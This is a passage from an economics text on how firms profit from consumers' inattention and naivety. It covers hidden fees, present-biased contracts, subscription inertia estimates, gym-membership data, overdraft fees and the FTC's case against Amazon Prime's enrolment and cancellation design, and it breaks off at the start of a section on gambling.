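A fair total price doesn't ensure that people buy the right things, though. Someone who values the account at only $30 would still open it because it appears to be free, and would end up $20 worse off. Heidhues and Kőszegi compare the overlooked charge to a subsidy, since both draw in customers whose benefit is less than the cost. They consider this a minor problem for bank accounts because most people should probably have one. But in earlier work, they calculated that such purchases could make up to half of the American credit-card market. That figure is tentative because it depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price.

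### What one customer gains by learning

Suppose one customer of a competitive bank works out how to avoid the overdraft fee. Under the invented figures above, this customer now pays $0 instead of $50, and the bank loses $50 on the account. One customer is too few to make the bank change its prices.

Competition has therefore removed the naive customers' average loss relative to customers in a fully informed market. But each of them could still save $50 by learning, as much as a monopolist's customer who learned to pay $100 instead of $150. This saving is available only while others go on paying the fee. If all the customers learned, the banks would lose their fee income and charge $50 for the account, so everyone would pay what they paid at the start.

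Total spending is the same in the two markets, so an economist who compared it might wrongly conclude that no customer had a reason to change. Customers could easily make the same mistake, since they have little reason to suspect that they could save $50 when an account is advertised as free.

If trading is free and dealers compete, the naive consumer in Laibson's three-day example would gain nothing from better foresight, because a sophisticated consumer who starts with 3, 2 and 1 also ends with 3, 2 and 1. Everyone in that market pays the same price for a unit of consumption, whereas two bank customers with the same account pay different totals because they use it differently.

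### What the protection depends on

Firms can return hidden revenue only if the visible price can fall far enough. With an overdraft fee of $70, competing banks would have to pay each new customer $20 to open an account. If they can't do this, for instance because people with no use for an account would open one just for the $20, the banks keep the difference.

Buyers also have to take the visible price fully into account. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider people who underestimate every part of the price by the same percentage, perhaps because they forget to add sales tax. These buyers respond less to a price cut, which has the same effect as a higher *t*. If they notice only 80 percent of each price, the firms' profit per customer rises by a quarter, from *t* to *t*/0.8.

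Misjudging quality can weaken competition in a similar way. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by Ran Spiegler in which several quacks sell treatments that are no better than doing nothing. Each patient hears one story about each option, including going untreated, and judges the option by that story. If only one quack's story ends in recovery, that quack has a monopoly over the patient, like the farmer whose apples seemed to save lives.

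Additional competitors may do little to help buyers who make such errors. Laibson gives figures for a market in which identical firms sell to people who misjudge each product by a random amount. Increasing the number of firms from ten to a million reduces the markup (price minus cost) to 0.001 percent of its earlier level if all errors within a fixed range are equally likely, but only to 32 percent if the errors follow a bell curve. The markup stays higher with a bell curve because buyers pick the product they overrate most, and even among a million products there tends to be a noticeable gap between their favourite and the next best.

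## The view that firms profit by leaving people inconsistent

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argued that firms in a competitive market will take any chance to profit, including from people's mistakes. If one firm passes up a chance, another will take it. This resembles Alchian's account of which firms survive, except that here the surviving practices are bad for customers.

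But correcting people's mistakes could be profitable too. If every bank in a town hides a $50 overdraft fee, a new bank could tell people about the fee, charge an honest price and take the other banks' customers. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why that doesn't happen.

### Who pays for the cheap account

So far, all the bank's customers have overlooked the overdraft fee. Heidhues and Kőszegi also consider a market in which only a share α of customers are naive, while the rest know about the additional price and can avoid it at no cost. A firm can then expect to collect αa<sub>max</sub> in additional charges from the average customer, and competition lowers the visible price by that amount:

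f = c + t − αa<sub>max</sub>.

Suppose half the customers are naive, an account costs $50 to provide, the overdraft fee is $50, and the banks are identical, so that *t* is zero. The visible price is then $50 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. Sophisticated customers pay only this price, $25 less than their accounts cost. Naive customers also pay the fee, which brings their total to $75, or $25 more than the cost. The banks break even, and the naive customers subsidise the sophisticated ones.

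| Share of customers who are naive | Visible price | Sophisticated customer pays | Naive customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0 | – | $50 |
| Half | $25 | $25 | $75 |
| One in ten | $45 | $45 | $95 |

Each customer who learns about the fee makes the account more expensive for those who haven't. Competition returns the whole fee to the people who pay it when everyone is naive, but if only a few are, most of the money goes to people who don't pay the fee.

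The people who pay may also be poorer. According to Armstrong and Vickers, as reported by Heidhues and Kőszegi, a minority of British bank customers paid overdraft fees, many of them repeatedly, and this minority had significantly lower incomes than the rest. Armstrong and Vickers cite a judge who called free banking funded by these fees a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

### Why no rival tells them

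Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) explains why an honest rival might fail. Suppose a new bank enters the market in which half the customers are naive. It charges $50 with no overdraft fee, and it can tell everyone, at no cost, about the other banks' fees. A customer who hears this can pay the new bank $50, or stay with the old bank, avoid the overdraft and pay $25. The customer stays, so the new bank gains nothing by telling its rivals' customers about the fees.

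Avoiding a fee usually takes some effort, such as checking a balance or moving money between accounts. If this effort is worth *e* to the customer, the old bank costs an informed customer 25 + *e*, which is less than $50 as long as *e* is below $25. In general, hiding the fee can last if

e < αa<sub>max</sub>.

If *e* were $30, informed customers would pay $55 at the old bank, and the honest bank would attract them. The same would happen if *e* were $10 but only one customer in ten were naive, because αa<sub>max</sub> would then be only $5. The practice can therefore end once enough people learn, unless the fee is very easy to avoid.

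Gabaix and Laibson use the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about parking, phone calls and room service when they book, but they spend $20 on them. These extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition lowers the advertised price to $80. A guest who knows about the extras can avoid them by bringing a mobile phone and taking taxis. Even counting $10 for the inconvenience, the stay costs that guest $90, less than the $100 that a hotel would need to charge if it made no profit on extras. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, because informing a customer makes that customer less profitable to every firm.

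Gabaix and Laibson were replying to Carl Shapiro, an economist who argued in 1995 that competition would eliminate such pricing. High prices for extras are wasteful because customers go to some trouble to avoid services that the firm could supply cheaply. Shapiro expected a rival to offer efficient prices, tell buyers that its total price was lower, and keep part of the saving. Gabaix and Laibson agree about the waste, but in their model the saving from efficient prices is smaller than the subsidy an informed customer would give up by switching.

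They also argue that firms would not hide prices if all their customers were rational, because a rational customer would assume a hidden price was high. Hidden prices are therefore evidence that some customers are naive, at least when the firm could reveal them cheaply. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. On Hewlett-Packard's website at the time, printing costs took more clicks to reach from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer.

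### When the visible price cannot fall

As in the earlier case of the $70 overdraft fee, firms keep some of the hidden revenue if the visible price has a floor. Heidhues and Kőszegi give several reasons for such a floor, besides the risk that people would open an account just for the payment. American law forbids mutual funds to favour new investors over existing ones, so a fund cannot pay people to join. A printer company cannot price its printers too low, or customers will buy a new one whenever they run out of ink. Suspicion can also create a floor, because a customer who sees a very low price may assume there is a catch and walk away. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that this distrust helps the firms, which would compete harder for customers who suspected nothing.

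*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) examines whether a firm would reveal hidden fees in a market with a price floor. The paper assumes that customers cannot avoid the fee once they buy, and that any firm can reveal every firm's fees to everyone at no cost. For example, suppose a service costs $50 to supply, the hidden fee is $70 and the visible price cannot go below zero. Each firm then charges nothing upfront and makes $20 per customer.

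If the service is worth $100 to customers, this cannot last, because a firm can reveal the fees, charge slightly less than $70 in total, and take the whole market at almost the same profit per customer. If the service is worth only $58, customers who know about the fees will not pay more than that, so a firm that reveals them earns at most $8 per customer. Two equal firms that stay silent each earn $20 from half the customers, or $10 for every customer in the market, so neither gains by revealing the fees. With three firms, each earns only about $6.67 by staying silent, so one of them will reveal the fees.

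Now suppose the service is worth $40, less than it costs to supply. A firm that told the truth could charge at most $40 and would lose $10 on every sale. No firm will do this, however many there are. In general, if *s* is a firm's share of the market and *v* is what the product is worth to customers, the firm stays silent when

s(f + a<sub>max</sub> − c) ≥ v − c.

When *v* is less than *c*, the right-hand side is negative and the condition always holds. Firms can therefore sustain deception most easily with products that nobody would buy if they understood the price.

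A good alternative product can make it easier for firms to keep deceiving their customers. Heidhues and colleagues apply their model to mutual funds. Actively managed funds charge management fees that many investors ignore, while index funds track the market at low cost. If a company explained the fees on its managed funds, customers would move to index funds, which earn very little because they compete fiercely. Sophisticated investors have already moved, so they put no pressure on the managed funds. A company that specialises in index funds, such as Vanguard, has some reason to educate investors, but Heidhues and colleagues expect it to do only a limited amount if doing so is costly and the company has little market power.

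They also argue that managed funds must be inferior products because the funds don't explain their fees or compete on them. This inference is weaker than the rest of the model because it assumes that one firm can easily teach everyone, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If investors are hard to teach, even a fund that was worth its cost might not explain its fees. The model also doesn't subtract the costs of marketing and entering the market from profits, and these could use up everything the firms earn from hidden fees.

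### Contracts that fit a wrong forecast

Firms can also earn money from people who know all the prices but misjudge their own behaviour. In *Contract Design and Self Control* (2004), DellaVigna and Malmendier worked out the most profitable contracts for customers who are present-biased and partly naive about it. They found that firms price each use below cost for activities with immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits, such as exercise, and above cost for activities with immediate benefits and delayed drawbacks, such as spending on a credit card.

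A sophisticated gym member might want this kind of pricing. In the earlier gym example, present bias lowers the value of a visit from 4 to −1 on the day. If the gym takes 5 off the price of each visit, going is worth 4 again. The gym can recover the money through its membership fee, and the member gets to exercise as planned.

The gym has a different reason to offer the same prices to naive members. Suppose a member expects to make ten visits a month but makes only five. Cutting the price of each visit by $1 makes the membership seem worth $10 more a month, so the gym can raise its monthly fee by $10 while losing only $5 on visits. Naive credit card customers, by contrast, underestimate how much they will borrow. Someone who expects to borrow nothing doesn't mind a high interest rate, so the card company can raise the rate without putting them off.

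Real gyms often charge a monthly fee and nothing per visit, and credit-card interest is well above the cost of lending. But Heidhues and Kőszegi note that high prices for indulgences are consistent both with firms helping customers control themselves and with firms profiting from their naivety. DellaVigna and Malmendier also predict that firms will make it hard to switch and charge more later in the contract, because customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. They find contracts matching their predictions in industries including life insurance, mobile phones and holiday time-shares.

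According to *Contract Design and Self Control*, time inconsistency harms consumers in these markets only if they are naive. Firms therefore benefit mainly from their customers' wrong forecasts. They have much less reason to care whether a customer's preferences conflict, because customers who know they are present-biased will pay for help.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2010 model of lending shows how a firm can choose terms that make a forecast go wrong. In a simplified version, a borrower can repay a loan in full on the first due date or repay later with interest. Suppose the loan is $100, and the borrower has a beta of 0.8 but expects it to be 0.9. The lender can choose the interest rate:

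- At 10 percent, paying $110 later will feel like paying $88 on the due date, so the borrower will delay. The borrower predicts that it will feel like $99, so they expect to delay and take the interest into account when they compare loans.
- At 30 percent, paying $130 later will feel like $104, so the borrower will repay on time, as expected.
- At 25 percent, paying $125 later will feel like $100, so the borrower is just willing to delay. But they predict that it will feel like $112.50, so they expect to repay on time and ignore the interest.

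The borrower makes a wrong forecast only if the rate is between about 11 and 25 percent. The lender earns the most from this mistake at 25 percent, so it chooses that rate. The same borrower, with the same preferences and beliefs, would seem to know themselves perfectly well at 10 or 30 percent.

If half the borrowers make this mistake and the other half repay on time, the average borrower pays $12.50 in interest. Competing lenders that can borrow for free return this money as cash back or air miles. They also lend too much, because each extra dollar of lending brings in an average of 12.5 cents in interest that borrowers didn't expect to pay. They keep increasing the loan until the last dollar is worth only 87.5 cents to the borrower. Sophisticated borrowers also get loans that are too large, since lenders can't distinguish them from the others, but they are still better off overall because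 of the cash back. Heidhues and Kőszegi see a close parallel in credit cards that charge no interest for the first month and high interest afterwards.

### Who would profit from correcting people

A naive bank customer would save $50 a year by learning about the overdraft fee, so in principle somebody could charge up to $50 for telling them. But a customer who doesn't know they have a problem has no reason to pay for a solution. This may be why sellers so often pay for advice.

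Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a model by the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani in which this happens. Suppose an adviser charges clients $100 and recommends a fund that costs them $200. The fund can raise its price to $300 and pay a $100 commission to the adviser, who can then offer free advice. Clients still pay $300 in total, so those who ignore the effect of commissions don't mind. But the commission gives the adviser a reason to recommend the fund, so the fund attracts more clients. Advisers who charge only their clients don't survive in this market.

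Takeshi Murooka modelled advisers who could warn their clients about a product's hidden fee. When the fee is large, the seller can afford to pay such a high commission that advisers would rather sell the deceptive product to a few people than attract many by exposing it. In the model, advisers therefore fail to warn clients when the clients have the most to lose. Heidhues and Kőszegi also cite a 2011 study in which researchers sent people to financial advisers, who tended to encourage them to chase past returns and buy actively managed funds. This roughly fits Murooka's prediction.

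Comparison websites can help people find cheap flights and hotels, but firms react to them. Glenn and Sara Ellison studied a retailer of computer parts that got most of its customers from a price-comparison site. Sellers competed intensely on the price of a low-quality product listed there. The retailer could earn more from upgrades, shipping and other extras once shoppers clicked through to its own site. The comparison site made shoppers very sensitive to the listed price but didn't help them compare the total cost of an order.

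Firms that sell commitment could help people whose preferences conflict, but only for some activities. Suppose a company pays a smoker now in return for an agreement to buy only its overpriced cigarettes. The contract is useless if the smoker can buy normally priced cigarettes at any shop. This problem doesn't arise with exercise, because a gym that subsidises visits won't lose them to rivals that charge the full cost. Heidhues and Kőszegi attribute this argument to Daniel Gottlieb, and add that people don't easily switch between some products with immediate benefits, such as credit cards.

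Buyers of commitment also have to know themselves well enough to choose the right contract. John argues in *When Commitment Fails* that people who don't fully understand their own time inconsistency often choose the wrong one and can be harmed by it. Carrera and colleagues' estimates of what gym members lost on their contracts support this. A firm that sells commitment can therefore profit when people wrongly forecast their own behavior, the same kind of mistake it offers to protect them from.

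### Leaving mistakes alone and encouraging them

A firm may leave customers' mistakes uncorrected without trying to cause them. When the visible price can fall freely, a firm in the basic model earns *t* per customer whether or not customers overlook a fee, so it has no reason to spend money on either educating or confusing them.

Heidhues and Kőszegi also point out that firms can end up with these contracts without malice or a theory of how their customers think, as long as trial and error leads them to the most profitable contract. Even a bank that wanted only to help people and break even could not fix the problem in a perfectly competitive market, because its honest account at $50 would look worse to naive customers than a rival's at $25.

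Firms with some market power can behave better. Customer-owned financial companies in the United States charge lower penalties than other companies, according to a study by Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman that Heidhues and Kőszegi cite. They also seem to charge more upfront, for example through higher introductory interest rates.

A price floor gives firms a reason to encourage customers' mistakes. Suppose every firm openly charges $50 for a service that costs $50 to provide, so nobody makes a profit. One firm then makes the market so confusing that customers notice only upfront prices. It charges nothing upfront and $70 in hidden fees, making $20 on each customer. More competitors would not stop this, because a firm that cannot profit from an honest price has more to gain from confusion.

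This argument assumes that one firm can confuse everybody, whereas the argument about revealing hidden fees assumes that one firm can educate everybody. As of 2018, Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no research on which assumption fits which markets. But they think confusing people has an advantage over educating them when firms must charge all their customers the same price. A firm that educates a few people has to lower its price for all its customers to win those few, while a firm that confuses a few people can sell to them at a high margin.

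Firms may also invest in finding new mistakes to profit from. Suppose a company in a market with a price floor invents a new $10 hidden fee, and all its rivals copy it. Visible prices cannot fall further, so every firm earns $10 more per customer. If the company had instead invented a product improvement that all its rivals could copy, it would have gained no advantage over them and could not have raised its price. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that firms in such markets can have a stronger incentive to invent hidden fees than to improve their products.

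Gabaix and Laibson give an example of a new way to hide a price. In the 2000s, Chase offered credit-card customers no interest on debts they transferred from other cards. The fine print let Chase put repayments towards the interest-free debt first, so new purchases kept accumulating interest until the customer had repaid the whole transfer. A sophisticated customer could avoid that interest by transferring a debt and never buying anything with the card. Gabaix and Laibson think that people eventually learn about any particular hidden charge, but that new customers, forgetfulness and new techniques can keep the practice of hiding charges going.

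Contracts can also make the mistake more common. Most Americans who buy life insurance give it up before the end of the term. Daniel Gottlieb and Kent Smetters explain this with a model in which buyers underestimate the chance that they will lose a job or otherwise need money. Insurers charge more in the early years and less later, so people who give up a policy early lose the cheaper cover they had already paid towards. The high early payments also make customers more likely to give up the policy, because they leave them with less money.

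Finally, a firm gains more from keeping people naive if it knows which of its customers are naive. Johannes Johnen modelled a firm that can identify them when its rivals cannot. In the market where half the customers are naive, a rival bank has to charge at least $25 upfront, because it doesn't know which kind of customer it will attract. The informed bank can offer its naive customers the same $25, collect the $50 fee, and make $25 on each of them after costs. It would lose this profit if they learned to avoid the fee, so it benefits if they stay naive, even without a price floor.

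There is some evidence that firms target people this way. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar found that credit-card companies offered less educated Americans cards with low introductory interest rates but high late fees and penalty rates. Another study found that lenders aimed advertisements for expensive mortgages at less sophisticated groups. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider this evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

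## How much firms earn from subscriptions and hidden fees

The models in the last two sections explain why a firm might leave its customers' mistakes alone, but not how much it earns from them. To measure that, economists need to know what the same customers would have paid without the mistakes. Subscriptions offer an unusual chance to find out, because a customer whose bank card expires often has to enter new card details to keep subscribing.

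### What happens when a card expires

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used a payment card network's records from August 2017 to December 2021 to study ten large American subscription services, including entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers. Their agreement with the network doesn't let them name the services, so they call them A to J. Each service charges customers every month until they cancel. When a bank replaces a customer's card, though, the customer usually has to give the service the new details or the subscription ends.

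Einav and colleagues followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years each, choosing customers whose cards changed 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up. The average service lost about 2 percent of its original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8 percent in each of the two months around a card replacement. The true jump is probably sharper, because the economists could not tell exactly when each new card arrived, so the measured effect is spread over two months.

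Some customers may have kept the service by moving it to another card while they waited for the replacement. This is hard to rule out completely because the records don't link one person's separate accounts. But people went back to using the account once they had the replacement card. The average account had 44.2 transactions in the month before the replacement, 36.8 in the month itself and 42.1 two months later, and spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully.

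### Inattention or effort

Two kinds of inertia could produce this pattern, and Einav and colleagues built a model of each. In both, a customer's net value *v* is what the service is worth to them that month minus its price. It changes over time according to

v<sub>t</sub> = ρv<sub>t−1</sub> + ε<sub>t</sub>,

where ρ is the share of last month's net value that carries over and ε is a random change. People sign up when *v* is positive, and some later find that it has become negative.

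In the inattention model, customers cancel as soon as they notice that *v* is negative. They notice with probability λ in an ordinary month, and always notice when a new card arrives. The average estimate of λ across the ten services is 0.18. At that rate, someone who permanently stops wanting a $10-a-month service will take 5.6 months on average to notice, and will make 4.6 unwanted payments, or $46. For service I, where λ is only 0.045, the same person would waste about $212.

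In the switching-cost model, customers always pay attention, but cancelling or entering a new card takes effort worth κ. They cancel in an ordinary month only if *v* is below −κ, and renew with a new card only if *v* is above κ. If κ is $8, a customer who loses $5 a month on the service keeps it, and one who gains $5 a month lets it lapse when the card expires. In both cases, the effort of acting outweighs the $5 at stake that month.

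The two models fit five of the services about equally well, and the inattention model fits the other five slightly better. Card records alone can't show which is right. Einav and colleagues think inattention probably matters more, though they call the evidence circumstantial. They note that the few studies directly comparing inattention with switching costs suggest the same, and that some of their own estimates of switching costs are implausibly large. They also cite a consumer survey in which nearly 90 percent of people underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions, and the average respondent spent more than three times their first guess.

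### About half the revenue

Einav and colleagues then simulated how long subscribers to each service would stay over ten years, with and without the inertia. The table shows the inattention model's results for four services whose subscribers would all eventually cancel.

| Service | Chance of noticing in a month | Average months subscribed | Months if always attentive | Extra revenue from inattention |
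|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 18% | 14.2 | 3.9 | 230% |
| J | 29% | 9.9 | 4.2 | 125% |
| C | 27% | 21.8 | 13.7 | 51% |
| G | 50% | 23.8 | 20.4 | 14% |

Customers of J and C are about equally attentive, but inattention raises J's revenue far more. An attentive customer would drop J after about four months and C after more than a year, so J can charge inattentive customers for many more months they don't want. Inattention therefore raises revenue most for services that people soon tire of.

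Across all ten services, inattention raises revenue by 87 percent on average. In the switching-cost model, the average increase is 120 percent, with a range of 17 to 259 percent. Einav and colleagues summarise both results in their published abstract by saying that the frictions roughly double revenue. People who cite this research, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023, can therefore give very different figures, depending on which model they use and whether they report the average or the range. Increases of 87 and 120 percent mean that inertia accounts for about 47 and 55 percent, respectively, of what an average service now earns from its subscribers.

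The switching-cost figure is harder to interpret as money from unwanted subscriptions. Einav and colleagues compare automatic renewal with a system in which every subscription ends each month unless the customer makes the effort to renew. Some customers who mildly like a service would let it lapse under that system, so part of the extra revenue from automatic renewal comes from customers who want the service.

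Both estimates also assume that the same people subscribe with or without automatic renewal. Suppose 100 people would join a $10-a-month service that asked them each month whether to continue, and would stay for 10 months on average. The service would earn $10,000. If automatic renewal keeps the same people for 19 months, it earns $19,000, or 90 percent more. But if 20 of them don't join because they expect to forget to cancel, it earns $15,200, or 52 percent more. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which automatic renewal deterred some people from subscribing.

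The estimates also hold prices fixed, so they measure revenue, not profit. If services compete for forgetful customers as banks compete for people who will overdraw, they may spend much of that revenue on longer free trials, lower prices or advertising. The doubling shows how much revenue a service could lose if its customers started paying attention, but the service may keep less than that as profit.

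Sellers gain more from some customers' inattention than from others'. About 1.4 percent of the cardholders had used a card to borrow cash, which is expensive and which economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. In the inattention model, the ratio of actual revenue to what sellers would earn if customers were fully attentive was 75 percent larger on average for this group. Einav and colleagues found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the areas where people shopped.

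### Paying for the gym

Unlike card networks, which record only payments, gyms that swipe members in at the door also record attendance. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) uses the records of 7,752 members of three New England clubs over about three years. At two of the clubs, members could pay between $70 and $85 a month with automatic renewal, buy a year's membership for ten times the monthly fee, or buy ten visits for $100.

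The main results cover 866 people who took the monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75.26 a month and went 4.36 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. The ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit, so they needed to go at least 7.5 times a month for the contract to be cheaper. About 80 percent of them would have saved money with the pass. Among those who joined early enough for the economists to follow them for several years, the average member spent $1,423 over the whole membership, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

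Not knowing about the cheaper option does not seem to explain this. One health insurer told its customers that they could get either a discount on the flat fee or visits at $6 each. Those who claimed the discount and chose the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

DellaVigna and Malmendier also interviewed 48 people at a shopping mall in California. Those who belonged to a gym expected to go 9.5 times the following month, more than twice as often as the New England members went. These were different people, and the sample was small. When the economists asked all 48 to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass. The other 18 still chose the $70 monthly fee, so wrong forecasts may not be the only reason people overpay. Some might want the flat fee to commit themselves to going, and others may dislike paying for each visit.

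Members were also slow to cancel. On average, monthly members paid $187 over the 2.31 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract. One in five waited at least four months. Cancelling required a letter or a trip to the club, an effort that DellaVigna and Malmendier value at less than $15.

Annual members also went to the gym too rarely in their first year to justify the fee. But their contracts ended unless they renewed, and many who seldom went did not. Over their whole membership, they lost no money on average compared with using the pass. Monthly members had paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months.

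### Forgetting to cancel and putting it off

A member who has stopped going may forget about the contract or keep postponing the cancellation letter. Suppose cancelling takes effort worth $10 and each day of delay costs $1 in fees. A consistent person compares $10 today with $11 tomorrow and cancels at once. A present-biased person with a beta of 0.7 values tomorrow's $11 at only 0.7 × $11 = $7.70, so they wait. If they are naive, they expect to cancel the next day, but then the same comparison makes them wait again.

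DellaVigna and Malmendier simulated how long people take to cancel when the effort required varies from day to day, so that even a procrastinator eventually reaches an easy day. A naive person with a beta of 0.7 took more than 60 days on average and had about a one in five chance of taking more than 120, much like the real members. A sophisticated person with a similar beta cancelled within about two weeks.

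Forgetting can explain the late cancellations too, but not why members expected to go so often or chose the flat fee. DellaVigna and Malmendier prefer a single explanation, overconfidence about either self-control or efficiency at getting things done. They found that members who paid more per visit also tended to cancel later, as they would if the same overconfidence caused both. The correlation was only about 0.19, however, so other causes could matter a great deal.

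By their figures, roughly 30 percent of the gyms' gains came from payments after members' last visits ($187 of the $614 average loss). The share is approximate because the two numbers come from slightly different groups of members. The other 70 percent came from people who were still going, but less often than they needed to. Some of that might reflect overconfidence about efficiency, which doesn't require conflicting preferences. But present bias probably caused much of it, given how strong it was among the gym members whom Carrera and colleagues studied.

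At the ten services in the card data, by contrast, inattention probably accounts for most of the excess revenue. A streaming subscription takes no willpower to use, and a model with no present bias reproduces the cancellations well. The data may hide some procrastinators, because a customer who keeps putting off a five-minute job looks the same as one who finds the job very burdensome. This could be why some of the estimated switching costs are implausibly large. But each of the ten services had at least half a million monthly subscribers in the data, while the three gyms had a few thousand members between them. Across all subscriptions, firms therefore probably earn more from people who aren't paying attention than from people whose preferences conflict.

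### Who pays overdraft fees

Overdraft fees are easier to count than forgotten subscriptions because each one is a separate charge. American banks collected about $15.5 billion in overdraft and bounced-payment fees in 2019. In a 2017 study of several large banks, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that about 9 percent of accounts paid about 79 percent of these fees. This is close to the earlier example, in which one bank customer in ten pays the fee.

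The holders of those accounts overdrew more than ten times a year, so they almost certainly knew about the fee. Some probably lost track of their balance. Others may have overdrawn on purpose because they had no cheaper way to borrow until payday. Fees for deliberate overdrafts are not evidence of a mistake, so the total is an upper limit on what banks earned from inattention.

### How to build a subscription trap

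A firm may also create its customers' inattention and switching costs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of doing this with Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery and video and cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and then made it hard for them to leave.

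According to the FTC, a shopper buying something on a phone reached a page that offered 30 free days of Prime. A panel covering the lower half of the screen had a yellow button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery with Prime". Small print near the top gave the monthly price but did not mention automatic renewal. The shopper had to scroll past the "No thanks" link or tap a small arrow next to the yellow button to read that the membership would continue until cancelled. Anyone who pressed the button joined Prime immediately, before placing the order. The order total on the last page left out the price of Prime, and the shopper could not remove Prime there.

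Joining took one or two clicks. The FTC described the way out on a phone, as it worked until about April 2023, in an earlier filing, the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023):

1. The customer tapped "My Account".
2. On the second page, they chose "Manage Prime Membership" from a menu.
3. On the third, they tapped "Manage membership".
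4. On the fourth, they tapped "Manage membership" again.
5. On the fifth, they tapped "End my Membership", which did not end it.
6. The sixth page thanked them and described the benefits they had used. They had to scroll down to find "Continue to Cancel", alongside buttons for keeping the benefits or getting a reminder later.
7. The seventh offered other ways to pay, and they had to choose "Continue to Cancel" again.
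8. The eighth had five buttons. The first three paused the membership, kept it or set a reminder. The fourth, further down, stopped the next renewal. Only the fifth, "End Now", cancelled at once.

To cancel Amazon Prime on a computer, a customer had to find the eleventh link in the third column of a menu and then go through four pages with fifteen options. Customers could join Prime through a Fire TV, Amazon's television device, but could not cancel on it.

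Amazon called this process Iliad. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* cites an Insider report, based on internal documents, that Prime cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced Iliad. This before-and-after comparison can't show that the extra pages caused the whole fall. An Amazon spokesperson told Vice that the FTC's claims were false.

The FTC also alleged that Amazon knew customers were enrolling in Prime without meaning to. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by its number of subscribers. Some employees asked for clearer pages, but at a meeting in June 2019 a senior executive allegedly told staff to deal with unwanted enrolments only if they could keep subscriber numbers up. An internal memo rejected "clarifying" the enrolment process because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. If the allegations are right, Amazon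 could have corrected its customers' mistakes but decided that would cost too much, as Heidhues and Kőszegi's models predict.

A shopper who thought the yellow button only sped up a delivery had missed some small print, partly because of where Amazon had put it. The shopper did not have conflicting preferences and had made no forecast about future behaviour. Such cases are probably missing from the card data, because Einav and colleagues excluded merchants that sell many products besides subscriptions. But these cases suggest that a firm can make its customers less attentive, and raise their switching costs, by redesigning a page.

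Amazon settled the FTC's case over Prime for $2.5 billion in September 2025, before a trial verdict. The FTC had put Prime's subscription fees at $25 billion a year, so the payment was about a tenth of one year's fees. In April 2025, the agency brought a similar case against Uber over its Uber One subscription, alleging that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber disputes this.

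### Rules for sellers

The FTC sued Amazon partly under a law on negative options, which are offers in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The law requires online sellers to disclose the terms, get consent and provide a way to cancel. In 2024, the FTC adopted a broader "click to cancel" rule, meant to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining it. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in making it. The FTC opened a new rulemaking in March 2026. New York City's own cancellation rule takes effect in October 2026.

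A British act passed in 2024 requires firms to send reminders before a subscription renews and to offer a simple way to cancel, but the government has delayed the start of these rules. From June 2026, a European Union directive requires online sellers to provide a button for withdrawing from a contract. The button is for using the existing right to withdraw in the first 14 days, so it does little for someone who forgets about a subscription for a year.

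Making cancellation easy reduces switching costs but doesn't help customers who have forgotten the subscription. A reminder helps them, though perhaps not if they read it and put off canceling. Einav and colleagues simulated a stronger rule, under which a subscription ends every six months unless the customer chooses to continue. The rule removed 45 percent of the excess revenue in the inattention model and 48 percent in the switching-cost model. Requiring a choice every month would remove all of it, but would also bother customers who want to keep their subscriptions.

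The losses did create pressure for change, but much of it fell on sellers. One customer who wastes $46 has little reason to overhaul their habits, whereas an agency can add up the losses of millions of people and sue the seller. The FTC says its investigation pressured Amazon to simplify cancellation in 2023. Customers could then leave more easily without becoming more attentive or less present-biased.

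Customers can also pay companies such as Rocket Money to find their unwanted subscriptions and help cancel them. Einav and colleagues note that these companies sell their help by subscription. Correcting this mistake is evidently profitable, at least once customers suspect that they have a problem. Like the legal rules, this help reduces how much forgetful people lose, which also weakens their reason to become less forgetful.

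## How gambling products earn money from inconsistent players

It is harder to tell what mistake, if any, someone is making when they lose money gambling than when they keep paying for a subscription they forgot. Gamblers decide to pay again with every bet, often hundreds of times an hour, and many of them accept that the house wins in the long run.

### Many small bets

The house edge is the average share of all the money bet that a game keeps. Suppose a slot machine has an edge of 8 percent and a player makes 600 one-dollar spins in an hour. The player loses 600 × $1 × 0.08 = $48 on average. They can start with less than $600 because the machine keeps paying back most of what they bet, and they can bet that money again.

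The player loses an average of 8 cents per spin, so the hourly loss depends heavily on speed. If the machine spun twice as fast, the same player would lose an average of $96 an hour. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a research review, describes an experiment in which 1,002 experienced gamblers played online roulette at either normal or reduced speed. Those playing the slower game gambled less money, even though they spent more time playing.

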